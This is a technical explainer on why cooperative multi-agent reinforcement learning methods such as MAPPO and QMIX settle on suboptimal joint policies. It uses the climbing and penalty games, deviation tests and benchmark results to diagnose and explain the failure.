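# Why cooperative multi-agent policy gradient and value-decomposition methods settle on poor joint policies, and how to get them out

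## Cooperative games, the agents' policies and the methods that train them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one reward that they all share. The agents may be robots mapping a room, controllers of neighbouring traffic lights, or the units on one side of a computer game. Although their interests do not conflict, they often fail to learn the best behaviour available to the team. They can settle on a way of acting that none of them can improve alone, although a much better one exists. This happens even in games with nine possible outcomes, where a person can find the best one at a glance.

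### The game and its smallest case

The standard model is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Craig Boutilier described in 1996. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which n agents share a set of states S and each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ. At every time step, all agents observe the full state s and simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment then gives every agent the same team reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agents try to maximise the expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

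Many real tasks hide part of the state from each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) mostly uses a model of such tasks called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent acts on its own history of observations. Hidden information makes the problem much harder in general, but teams settle on poor joint policies even when every agent sees the full state, so the fully observed model is enough to explain why.

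Its simplest case is the one-step matrix game: a single state, one choice per agent, one reward, and the game is over. Two such games from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, have served as test cases ever since. Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column, so (2, 3) means row 2 and column 3. The first is the climbing game:

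| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The second is the penalty game, in which k is zero or negative:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | k | 0 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 0 | k |

Papers print these tables differently. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give the climbing game exactly as above. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, print it transposed and with the rows in reverse order. The 6 is in the same row as the 7 in the table above, but in the same column as the 7 in a transposed table. Transposing swaps the two agents, which matters whenever someone quotes figures for one agent, because the climbing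 game is not symmetric between them. Claus and Boutilier put the 10s in the penalty game on the other diagonal, which only renumbers one agent's actions.

Papoudakis and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both repeat each game for 25 rounds and report the total payoff. In the climbing game, a score of 275 therefore means the team found the joint action that pays 11, and 175 means it settled on the one that pays 7. In the penalty game, a score of 250 corresponds to a payoff of 10 per round, and 50 to a payoff of 2.

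### An equilibrium need not be the best joint policy

A joint policy is the rule by which all agents together choose their actions. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected return by changing its own part while the others keep theirs. With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that raised one agent's return would raise the whole team's. But a Nash equilibrium may not be the best joint policy, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) stress in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. The team can sometimes do better only if two or more agents change their parts together.

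The climbing game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. One is (1, 1), worth 11. The other is (2, 2), worth 7: if agent 1 leaves it, the reward drops to −30 or 0, and if agent 2 leaves it, to −30 or 6. To get from the 7 to the 11 both agents must switch at once, because whoever goes first costs the team 37 points. The 5 at (3, 3) is no equilibrium, since agent 1 can move up to row 2 and collect 6. (There is also an equilibrium in which each agent plays action 1 with probability 5/16 and action 3 otherwise, for an expected 3.44, but it is a saddle point: a small joint nudge in the right direction raises the reward.)

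Claus and Boutilier observed this same chain of small gains in agents that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. The pair first settled near (3, 3). Agent 1 then began to favour row 2, agent 2 followed to column 2, and they stayed there. Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem that play between such learners converges to an equilibrium under suitable conditions, chiefly that exploration fades while every action still gets tried infinitely often. The theorem does not guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium.

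In the penalty game, (1, 3) and (3, 1) are both optimal, each worth 10, and (2, 2) is an equilibrium worth only 2. The agents may settle on the safe (2, 2), which Claus and Boutilier found more likely the larger the penalty. Or they may aim for different optima, with agent 1 playing row 1 and agent 2 playing column 1, and receive the penalty k. Matignon and colleagues call this second failure the Pareto-selection problem. The team fails to agree on one of several equally good plans, which can happen even if the agents have no tendency to settle on the worse equilibrium.

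### Joint policies and product policies

In its most general form a joint policy π(a | s) can assign any probabilities it likes to the joint actions. A product policy has each agent draw its action independently of the others, given the state:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

The saving is large because seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions but only 42 individual ones. However, the team can no longer correlate its agents' actions. In the penalty game with k = −100, a joint policy that plays (1, 3) half the time and (3, 1) the other half earns 10 in every round. If each agent instead tosses its own coin to choose between actions 1 and 3, the four corner cells come up equally often and the expected reward is −45, even though each agent's action probabilities are unchanged.

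Restricting the agents to product policies doesn't lower the best return they can achieve. As Amato notes, some optimal joint policy is always deterministic, and a deterministic joint policy is a product policy in which every factor puts probability 1 on a single action. The restriction causes trouble during learning, because the intermediate policies must be product policies too. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), for instance, constructs a two-agent task where policy gradient over product policies ends up at a suboptimal deterministic joint policy, even though the better one is also a product policy.

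With full observation, treating the whole team as one agent whose actions are the joint actions avoids the problem in principle, and ordinary single-agent methods apply. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also points out that the reduction is sound only for a central planner. It preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each separate learner will move toward.

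Most current methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own information. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to planning for Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally. The term "centralised training" therefore doesn't specify how much of the training is centralised, and many methods still update each agent's policy with a separate gradient step.

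### How the policy gradient scores an action

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises expected return. For two agents in a one-step game with product policies, the expected team reward is

J = Σ π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂) r(a₁, a₂)

with the sum running over all joint actions. Let θ₁ stand for the parameters of agent 1's policy. Only π₁ depends on them, so the gradient for agent 1 is

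∇J = Σ ∇π₁(a₁) Q₁(a₁), where Q₁(a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂) r(a₁, a₂)

The first sum is over agent 1's actions and the second is over agent 2's. Q₁(a₁) determines whether action a₁ gains or loses probability. It is the team reward for a₁, averaged over agent 2's current policy. The best reward a₁ could earn is only one term in that average, weighted by the probability that agent 2 plays the matching action. In a game with many states, the formula has the same form, but the long-run value of the joint action, Q(s, a), replaces the reward, and the average is over all partners' current policies in state s.

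In the climbing game, suppose agent 2 plays each column a third of the time. Agent 1's three actions then have expected payoffs of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so the first action, which can lead to the 11, ranks last. If agent 2 always played column 1 in the same game, they would be 11, −30 and 0. When agent 1 picks rows at random, agent 2's actions have expected payoffs of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so agent 2 also prefers its third action. Relative overgeneralization is preferring an action because it does well on average against partners who are still exploring, even though another action is better with a coordinated partner.

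In a two-action example from *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), J = 3φ₁φ₂ − φ₁ − φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the agents' probabilities of choosing action 1. The slope of J with respect to φ₁ is 3φ₂ − 1, so it depends only on agent 2's probability.

This averaging is older than policy gradients and occurs even when agents learn the game's payoffs. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, that register only their own actions and rewards, with joint-action learners, that estimate the value of every cell in the table. The joint-action learners performed only slightly better. They still weighted the cells by their beliefs about the partner when choosing an individual action, so they arrived at much the same scores as the independent learners.

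### Actor, critic, advantage and the clipped step

The actor is the policy, usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action. These probabilities often come from a softmax, in which the network gives each action a number, called its logit, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Raising one logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. After training, an agent needs only the actor.

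The critic is a second learned function, which estimates the expected return under the current policy. In its simplest form it is a state value V(s). After each step, training compares V(s) with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The difference, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the temporal-difference error, and training adjusts V(s) to shrink it. The critic evaluates only the agents' current policies, so its estimates don't show what the agents could achieve with better ones.

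The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action does than the current policy's expected return. For a softmax policy in a one-step game, the gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, so the logits of actions with positive advantage rise and those of actions with negative advantage fall. With both agents uniform in the climbing game, V is −3.44 and agent 1's advantages are −2.89, −2.22 and 5.11. In practice, algorithms estimate advantages from sampled play, commonly with a weighted sum of successive temporal-difference errors, and each sample depends on the partner's action as well as the agent's own. When agent 1 plays row 1 here, the sampled advantage is 14.44, −26.56 or 3.44 depending on agent 2's action, with a mean of −2.89.

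PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the actor-critic method that most recent multi-agent work starts from; John Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017. It reuses each batch of experience for several updates, which is risky, since the data describe the policy from before the first of them. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

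min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise the probability vanishes once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If it is negative, the incentive to lower the probability vanishes below 1 − ε. An action with probability 0.33 thus earns nothing further by rising past 0.4 in one round of updates. The clip restrains how far the policy moves, and the sign of the advantage still decides which way. A slow step towards row 3 in the climbing game is still a step towards row 3.

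### The families of methods

Independent learners apply a single-agent algorithm to each agent and treat its partners as part of the environment. The usual example is independent PPO (IPPO), which keeps both the actor and the critic local to each agent.

Methods with a centralised critic keep the actors separate but give the critic more information than the actors during training. MAPPO is PPO with a critic that estimates the value of the global state. MADDPG gives its critics all agents' observations and actions, and trains each actor using the critic's gradient with respect to that agent's action. COMA also learns a value for joint actions. It computes an agent's advantage by taking the value of the joint action and subtracting the average value over actions drawn from that agent's current policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

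HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents one at a time, so that each agent's update accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. HATRPO explicitly limits how far a policy may move in one update, and HAPPO approximates that limit with PPO's clipping.

Value decomposition learns one value function per agent, with no separate actor, and combines these functions into a value for the joint action. Each agent then plays the action with the highest value under its own function. VDN adds the individual values, while QMIX combines them through a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises (monotonic mixing). *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out the condition that lets agents choose separately, called Individual-Global-Max (IGM). It requires the agents' individual best actions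 to form the best joint action under the learned team value. Because each agent picks its action independently, the result is again a product policy, in this case a deterministic one.

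## How to tell that a team has settled on a poor joint policy

A training curve that rises and then levels off looks the same whether the team has found the best joint policy or got stuck at a worse one. In most tasks nobody knows the highest possible return, so the plateau can't be compared with it. The easiest check is to run the same training method on a game whose best joint policy can be worked out by hand.

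### Games with a known best score

Zhao and colleagues ran MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on the climbing and penalty games. They also ran two methods built to explore more widely. MAVEN makes the agents' joint value depend on a shared latent variable, so that they explore in a coordinated way, and NA-MAPPO adds random noise to MAPPO's advantage estimates. The total payoffs over 25 rounds were:

| Game | Best possible | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAVEN | NA-MAPPO |
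|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 275 | 175 | 175 | 150 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty, k = −25, −50, −75 or −100 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Dividing the scores by 25 gives the payoff per round, and the 175s and the 50s all match a team that plays (2, 2). HATRPO's 150 is harder to explain because it comes to 6 per round, and no equilibrium of the climbing game yields 6. The cell (2, 3) does, but agent 2 can raise the payoff to 7 by switching to column 2. Either training stopped before the team reached (2, 2), or the 150 is an average over runs that ended in different cells. Zhao and colleagues report no spread for these scores, so either explanation is possible.

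The row for k = 0 is a useful control because it removes only the penalty. The two best cells still give a reward of 10, (2, 2) is still an equilibrium worth 2, and there are still nine joint actions to try, but every method finds one of the best cells. Against a partner who picks at random, action 1 averages (k + 10)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3, so action 2 has the higher average once k falls below −8. All four penalties at which the methods failed are well below −8.

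The best joint action is also known in some larger games. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the climbing game to three agents, with a single best joint action. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) uses games with four agents and nine actions each, or 6,561 joint actions. In one game, the team earns 10i if all four agents play action i, and −40 otherwise. In a harder version, the penalty rises with the reward, so each step towards the best joint action is riskier than the last.

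### Change one agent's action, then several

A method's results on these games may not match its performance on the task someone cares about, so the trained team itself needs to be tested. One test, based on the definition of a Nash equilibrium, is to check whether any agent can improve the shared reward by changing its policy alone. Passing this test isn't enough, because an equilibrium of a shared-reward game can fall short of the best joint policy by an arbitrarily large amount, as Garrido-Merchán proves.

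Freeze the trained policies and estimate V(s), the return they earn from state s. Then choose a group C of agents, have its members take some other actions a_C in that state, and let everyone go back to the trained policies afterwards. The gain from the change is

Δ(s, a_C) = Q(s, a_C, π₋C) − V(s)

where π₋C stands for the trained policies of the agents outside the group. Start with groups of one. If some agent can raise the return by itself, the team is not at an equilibrium, and longer training or a better critic may be all it needs. If no agent can, try pairs. When the only changes that raise the return involve two or more agents at once, the team has settled on a poor joint policy.

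When a team plays (2, 2) in the climbing game, its reward falls if either agent changes its action alone. If both agents change, three of the four possible joint actions also lower the reward, and the fourth, (1, 1), raises it by 4.

The number of changes to try grows quickly with the number of agents that change actions together. Seven agents with six actions each have 35 single changes in a state and 525 changes by pairs, but 279,935 alternatives in all. In some tasks, testing only single agents and pairs misses a better joint policy. Suppose the team in the four-agent game from *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* has settled on action 5, worth 50. Changes by one, two or three agents all produce −40, and only a switch by all four to a higher action raises the reward. The test therefore has to include changes by at least as many agents as the better plan requires, a number that can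 usually be worked out from the rules of the task.

In tasks with many states, a test that checks only the states a trained team visits can miss a better joint policy. With its partners fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem, and a standard result says that if no change of a single action helps in any state, no change of policy helps either. The same holds for a group that chooses its actions together. But the result covers every state, including those the team never visits. Two robots that have learned to stay away from a heavy box won't show a gain from a joint push in any state on their usual route, because they are never next to the box. One remedy is to start the test from states that a person or another policy has set up. Another is to freeze all agents but two and retrain those two as one agent that picks pairs of actions. If the pair improves the return where neither agent could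 alone, this confirms the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the retraining may have failed.

When agents act on their own observation histories, a search for improvements to one agent's policy should include policies with more memory than the trained one. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a case where this larger search is unnecessary. In its model, a transmitter and a receiver share one reward. An equilibrium among policies that don't change over time remains an equilibrium when the agents may use their full histories, provided that the histories on the transmitter's side stay synchronised.

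*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test to separate relative overgeneralization in execution from relative overgeneralization in training. A team has the execution problem if one agent could raise the return by seeing the others' actions before choosing its own. The coin-tossing agents in the penalty game have it, because if agent 1 could see agent 2's column, it would always pick the matching row and the team would earn 10 instead of −45.

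The training problem concerns the partners that an agent learns to expect. An agent has this problem if its best policy for those partners leaves the pair further from the optimal joint policy than its best policy for optimal partners would. Sheng and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the climbing game, a team that always plays (2, 2) has the training problem but passes the execution test, because row 2 is agent 1's best response to column 2 even if it knows agent 2 will play that column. The problem arose in training, while the agents' partners were still unreliable, and the execution test can't detect it once they are predictable. Checking whether the team would do better if both agents switched to (1, 1) still detects it.

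### Repeat over seeds and starting policies

The basin of attraction of a joint policy is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that joint policy. One training run samples only one starting policy, so it may give a poor idea of how large the basins are, and an average over runs can mix results from different basins.

In the climbing game, Papoudakis and colleagues report a mean score of 175 for MAPPO, IPPO, VDN and QMIX. The spread over five runs is zero for MAPPO and IPPO, so all their runs ended at the joint action worth 7. The spread is 54.77 for VDN and QMIX. If that is a standard deviation, it fits scores of 275, 175, 175, 125 and 125, which would mean that one run found the best joint action, two settled on the one worth 7, and two settled on the one worth 5. Independent Q-learning has a mean of 195 and a spread of 67.82, which fits two of the five runs finding the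 best joint action. These scores come from the point in training at which each method's average was highest, so they show each method at its best. A list of where each run ended would have been more informative than the means.

*Negotiated Reasoning* tests MADDPG on two versions of Max of Three, a game with continuous actions. On the easier version, MADDPG averaged 2.08 with a spread of 4.63, while the best method scored 9.60. This suggests that a minority of MADDPG runs reached the high peak in reward. On the harder version, MADDPG averaged −0.66 with a spread of 0.67, which suggests that hardly any runs reached it.

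If someone can write a better joint policy by hand, it's worth starting a few training runs close to it. If the team stays there, it can represent and keep the better policy, so the problem is that training doesn't reach that policy from ordinary starting points. If the team drifts away, the critic or the value representation is the first thing to check.

### Faults that look similar

Low returns can also come from too little exploration, which needs a different fix. The simplest way to distinguish the two causes is to log how often the team tried the better joint action. In a nine-cell matrix game, agents that start out choosing at random hit each cell about once in nine rounds. Papoudakis and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO for 2.5 million steps, so those agents had plenty of chances to see the 11. In the multi-robot warehouse benchmark RWARE, by contrast, robots receive a reward only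 for a completed delivery, so a team that rarely completes one has little chance to learn that deliveries are rewarded. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, QMIX scored 0.30 and MAPPO scored 49.42. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the value-based methods' failure to the scarcity of rewards.

One fault can also lead to the other. Agents that are punished for uncoordinated attempts stop making them, and the good joint action then becomes rare in the data, so the log should cover all of training, especially the beginning. Removing the penalty gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the search problem unchanged. *UNeVEn* (2020) does this in a game where eight predators hunt three prey, and at least three predators must surround an animal and take the capture action at the same time. The reward for a capture is 1. With no penalty for a failed attempt, VDN and QMIX both solve the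 task, so they can find a three-way capture by chance. Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives more weight to good joint actions, solves it with a penalty of 0.004 but fails at 0.008 and above.

A mismatch of conventions between teams is a different problem from a poor joint policy. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents that each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on the first symbol and another on the second. Both teams are optimal, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0.

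In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) measured how far scores can drop when agents are given unfamiliar partners. They trained four IPPO agents on a game in which each agent acts and also predicts the others' actions, with the accuracy of the predictions as the shared reward. Agents with memory scored 9.97, close to the optimum. Agents that received no observations still scored about 9, since they could agree on a fixed routine and predict that. When two of the four agents were replaced with partners that followed fixed rules, the scores of every type of agent fell to between 4 and 5. Such a fall shows that the agents depend on familiar partners. It doesn't show that the original team could have found a better joint policy, and in this game the original teams had little room to improve.

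Agents within a team can also be mismatched, as in the Pareto-selection problem. In the penalty game, the deviation test distinguishes a mismatch from the outcome at (2, 2), because either agent can fix a mismatch by changing its own action.

The remaining possible cause of low returns is hidden information. Training a second team whose actors see the full state and comparing the two teams' returns tests for this. Information did limit performance in a game from Tessera and colleagues, where agents trained from scratch alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict the partners, agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed. By contrast, the climbing game has no hidden information, but teams still get stuck in it.

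### Larger tasks that punish a lone attempt

Matrix games have no movement, timing or hidden state. Several larger tasks keep the feature that makes these matrix games hard, a joint action that earns a high reward when every agent takes part but is penalized when one agent tries it alone.

In Push-Box, two agents must push a box at the same time. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for pushing without the partner, and the best possible return in the resulting task is known to be 1.6 per episode. MAPPO scored 0, which is what a team that had given up pushing would score. Their optimistic variant of MAPPO reached 1.6, and so did CMAE, which trains a separate exploration policy from counts of the states visited. So exploration can solve the problem if it is directed well enough, even though the noise in NA-MAPPO didn't solve the matrix games. But CMAE stores its values in a table, and the resources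 it needs grow exponentially with the size of the task. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has a similar task in which agents push a boulder to the edge of a grid and are penalized for trying alone. Its best return is also known to be 1.35 per agent, with 1 for finishing and an average of 0.35 for the pushes along the way.

Predator-prey games are the most common test of this kind. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as an extension of the stag hunt, a game in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each safely catch something smaller alone. As the penalty for a lone capture grows, the predators become more likely to avoid trying to capture at all.

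Versions of the predator-prey task differ in the number of predators, the reward and the penalty, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. It is more informative to track how one method's score changes as the penalty rises. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a capture by two or more predators earns a reward of 10. VDN learns the task when the penalty for a lone attempt is 2 and fails completely when it is 4. *PAC* (2022) tests eight predators against eight prey, with no penalty and with a penalty of 2, and finds that policy gradient methods do worse than value-based ones. It suggests relative overgeneralization as a possible reason, along with a poor trade-off in how those methods represent the joint policy.

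Retraining agents together as a deviation test can fail because the learning problem is too hard, even though central control removes the need for agents to guess each other's actions. In the predator-prey game in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), without the penalty, a fully centralised policy did about as well as a decentralised one, but it could not learn to capture properly once the penalty applied. The paper attributes this to the size of the combined observations and the crude way the network joined them.

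The same paper describes a symptom visible on screen, where all the predators crowd into a corner of the grid. Zhao and colleagues also found recordings helpful. In one layout of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, HAPPO learned to have one agent make all the deliveries, although the pair could deliver faster by circling the kitchen together. MAPPO's results on that layout varied widely between runs. Zhao and colleagues speculate that relative overgeneralization caused both results, but a recording alone can't rule out the other causes.

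### The benchmark record of MAPPO and IPPO

PPO-based methods nevertheless have a strong record on standard benchmarks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested PPO on the particle environments (small navigation tasks), the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), Google Research Football and the card game Hanabi. With minimal tuning and no game-specific changes, PPO matched the final performance of leading methods that reuse old data. Papoudakis and colleagues provide perhaps the most telling evidence, because they ran both the matrix games and the larger benchmarks in one study. Of the nine methods they tested, MAPPO had the highest mean return in all three warehouse tasks and on the SMAC map 3s5z, and IPPO came second in two of the warehouse tasks. Yet in the penalty game, with k at −25 or below, both scored 50 out of 250 in every run.

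These results establish that PPO is a good optimiser for teams. It copes with long tasks, sparse rewards and several agents learning at once, so MAPPO is a good first method to try. The results don't establish that PPO finds the best joint policy, because benchmark comparisons mostly rank methods against each other. For example, Papoudakis and colleagues summarise their larger tasks by scaling each score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. They rightly leave the matrix games out of that summary. In the penalty game with k = −100, eight methods score 50.00 and MADDPG scores 49.97, so the scale would give a 1 to eight methods that collect only a fifth of the available payoff.

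SMAC is a particularly weak test of this failure. In each of its maps, a team of units fights opponents that follow fixed rules. *SMACv2* (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's own number. On the easy maps, they did as well as policies with normal observations. On harder maps such as 27m_vs_30m, they did much worse but still won often. A memorised sequence of moves can evidently win many of these battles. Papoudakis and colleagues also observe that on the smaller maps each agent can earn a fairly high return from its own observations, without much coordination. A high win rate shows that a team has solved that map, but gives little idea of how the same method would do on a task where several agents must act at once and the team is penalised if only some of them do.

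*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested that concern on tasks without opponents and found that many algorithms that lead on SMAC and football can fall behind standard baselines on these tasks. The tasks include Box Pushing, in which the large box brings the highest reward but moves only when two agents push it side by side. A team can earn a respectable score from the small boxes alone, so Box Pushing is a good candidate for the deviation test.

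### Process measures and certified cooperation

Two studies from 2026 measure more than the return. One of them, *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), measures how the agents work together, for example how often they get in each other's way. In its testbed, agents choose tasks spread over a map. If several pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others stand idle for that step. In 121 of 276 comparisons between pairs of methods, the two returns were within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, such conflicts left one method's agents idle at least twice as often as the other's.

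Such counts are good at finding the moments where a deviation test is worth running. They are weaker as evidence that the return could be higher. When Cardei and colleagues added a penalty for conflicting choices during training, conflicts fell by 22 per cent for one method, 12 per cent for QMIX and 4 per cent for independent Q-learning, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4 per cent in every case. Fewer conflicts can also be a bad sign. In a small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked one another, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7 for IPPO's. (Papoudakis and colleagues had found the opposite order in a small four-robot warehouse, with 27.0 for MAPPO and 19.8 for IPPO after the same 40 million training steps. A method's record on a single task depends a good deal on the implementation.)

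*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) instead selects tasks that a team can complete only by cooperating, so completing one shows that the team cooperated. In its grid world, agents must reach exits, and coloured laser beams kill any agent of a different colour. An agent of the same colour as a beam can block it by standing in it, which lets a teammate pass. A logic solver checks randomly generated layouts and keeps only those where every way of getting all the agents out within the time limit involves such help.

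In one experiment, five algorithms were trained on 500 layouts, each a five-by-five grid with two agents and one laser, and tested on 500 new ones. On layouts that the agents could finish without helping each other, MAPPO got both agents out in 78.8 per cent of episodes. On layouts that required help, it got both out in 0.2 per cent. Its exit rate (the share of agents that got out) was still 43.6 per cent on those layouts, because exactly one agent escaped in 87 per cent of episodes. IPPO's results were almost the same. Across the five algorithms, when one agent escaped, the other was usually still alive when time ran out, stuck on the wrong side of the beam.

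The rewards make this outcome look much like the failure in the climbing game. Each exit adds 1, getting everyone out adds another 1, and a death subtracts 1. If the agent that could block the beam waits in it while its teammate stays put, it delays or loses its own reward. If the teammate walks into the beam unprotected, it dies. The team gains only if both change what they do. However, this resemblance does not yet establish the cause. The agents had one million training steps, the blocking agent receives no direct reward for helping, and Molinghen and colleagues leave open whether the obstacle is the training budget, exploration or credit assignment between the agents.

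## Why separate gradient steps stop at a poor joint policy

Policy gradient can end at the worse of two equilibria even in a small game with no hidden information and no sampling noise. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* contains such a game. It has one state and two agents, who each choose action a or b. The team's reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ.

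### Two agents with two actions

Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses a, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

J has slope 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q. Each agent's gradient step therefore raises its probability of playing a only when the other agent plays a more than a third of the time. Both slopes are zero at (1/3, 1/3), where the team earns 2/3. This point is a saddle because J rises if both probabilities move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions.

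The game is small enough to work out where every start leads. Suppose both agents follow the exact gradient in tiny steps, and a probability that reaches 0 or 1 stays there for as long as its slope points outward (projected gradient flow). Away from the edges,

d(p + q)/dt = 3(p + q − 2/3) and d(p − q)/dt = −3(p − q)

The difference between p and q shrinks, while their sum moves away from 2/3. If p + q starts below 2/3, both agents end up always playing b. If it starts above, both end up always playing a. The edges of the square don't change this, because the flow either pushes the pair back inside or slides it along the edge to the same corner. The basin of attraction of the worse corner is therefore a triangle with area 2/9, or 22 per cent of the possible starts.

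*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* mentions only the half of this basin where p and q are both below 1/3. A start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.05 is in the other half. Agent 1 plays action a often enough at first that agent 2 begins to play it more, and q rises to about 0.24. Meanwhile, agent 1 plays a less and less, and both agents end up at b.

A single controller choosing among the four joint actions would not get stuck at (b, b). Its expected reward is twice the probability of (a, a) plus the probability of (b, b). This function is linear, so it has no suboptimal local optima, and moving a small probability ε from (b, b) to (a, a) always raises the reward by ε. Two separate agents can't make that move because they choose their actions independently. If both start at b and each shifts probability ε to a, they both choose a with probability only ε² and choose different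 actions with probability close to 2ε. The expected reward changes by −2ε + 3ε², which is a loss until ε exceeds 2/3.

Now let a mismatch cost the team c instead of paying nothing. The saddle moves to the point where both probabilities equal

(1 + c) / (3 + 2c)

This threshold is 1/3 when c = 0 and 0.478 when c = 10, and it approaches 1/2 without reaching it as c grows. The worse basin grows with it, to 46 per cent of the square at c = 10 and nearly half for very large c. A team that starts by choosing uniformly at random still reaches the better joint policy, however large c is. Against a random partner, a averages (2 − c)/2 and b averages (1 − c)/2, so a stays ahead by 1/2 for any c.

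Random starts also succeed when the two kinds of mismatch give different rewards, provided that (a, a) and (b, b) are both equilibria. At p = q = 1/2, the two slopes add up to r(a, a) − r(b, b). This sum is positive if (a, a) is the better equilibrium, so p + q starts to rise, and it keeps rising. One agent may become less likely to choose a for a while, but the other agent's probability of choosing a rises by more.

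This agrees with Wei and Luke's remark that relative overgeneralization needs at least three actions per agent, if "average" means an average over a partner who picks at random. But their remark holds only for two agents. Suppose three agents choose between a and b, and earn 2 if all choose a, 1 if all choose b, −3 if exactly two choose a, and 0 if only one does. Against two random partners, a averages −1 and b averages −0.5, so all three agents move toward b.

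### What a third action changes

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-agent game with actions A, B and C. The team earns 3 if both agents choose A and −6 if only one does. If the team earns nothing when neither chooses A, an agent prefers A only when its partner plays A with probability above 2/5. A random partner plays A a third of the time, so both agents learn to avoid A. If B and C were one action, a random partner would play A half the time, and the same rewards would lead both agents to A. The outcome therefore depends on the number of alternatives to A as well as the size of the penalty.

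In the climbing game the second and third actions do different kinds of damage, which shows when either one is removed for both agents. These are the average rewards against a partner who picks at random among the actions that remain:

| Actions left in the game | Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| All three | 2 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
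| 1 and 2 | Both | −9.5 | −11.5 | – |
| 1 and 3 | Both | 5.5 | – | 2.5 |

With only two actions left, action 1 has the higher average payoff, and a random start leads to the payoff of 11. Both agents drift towards action 3 only when all three actions are available.

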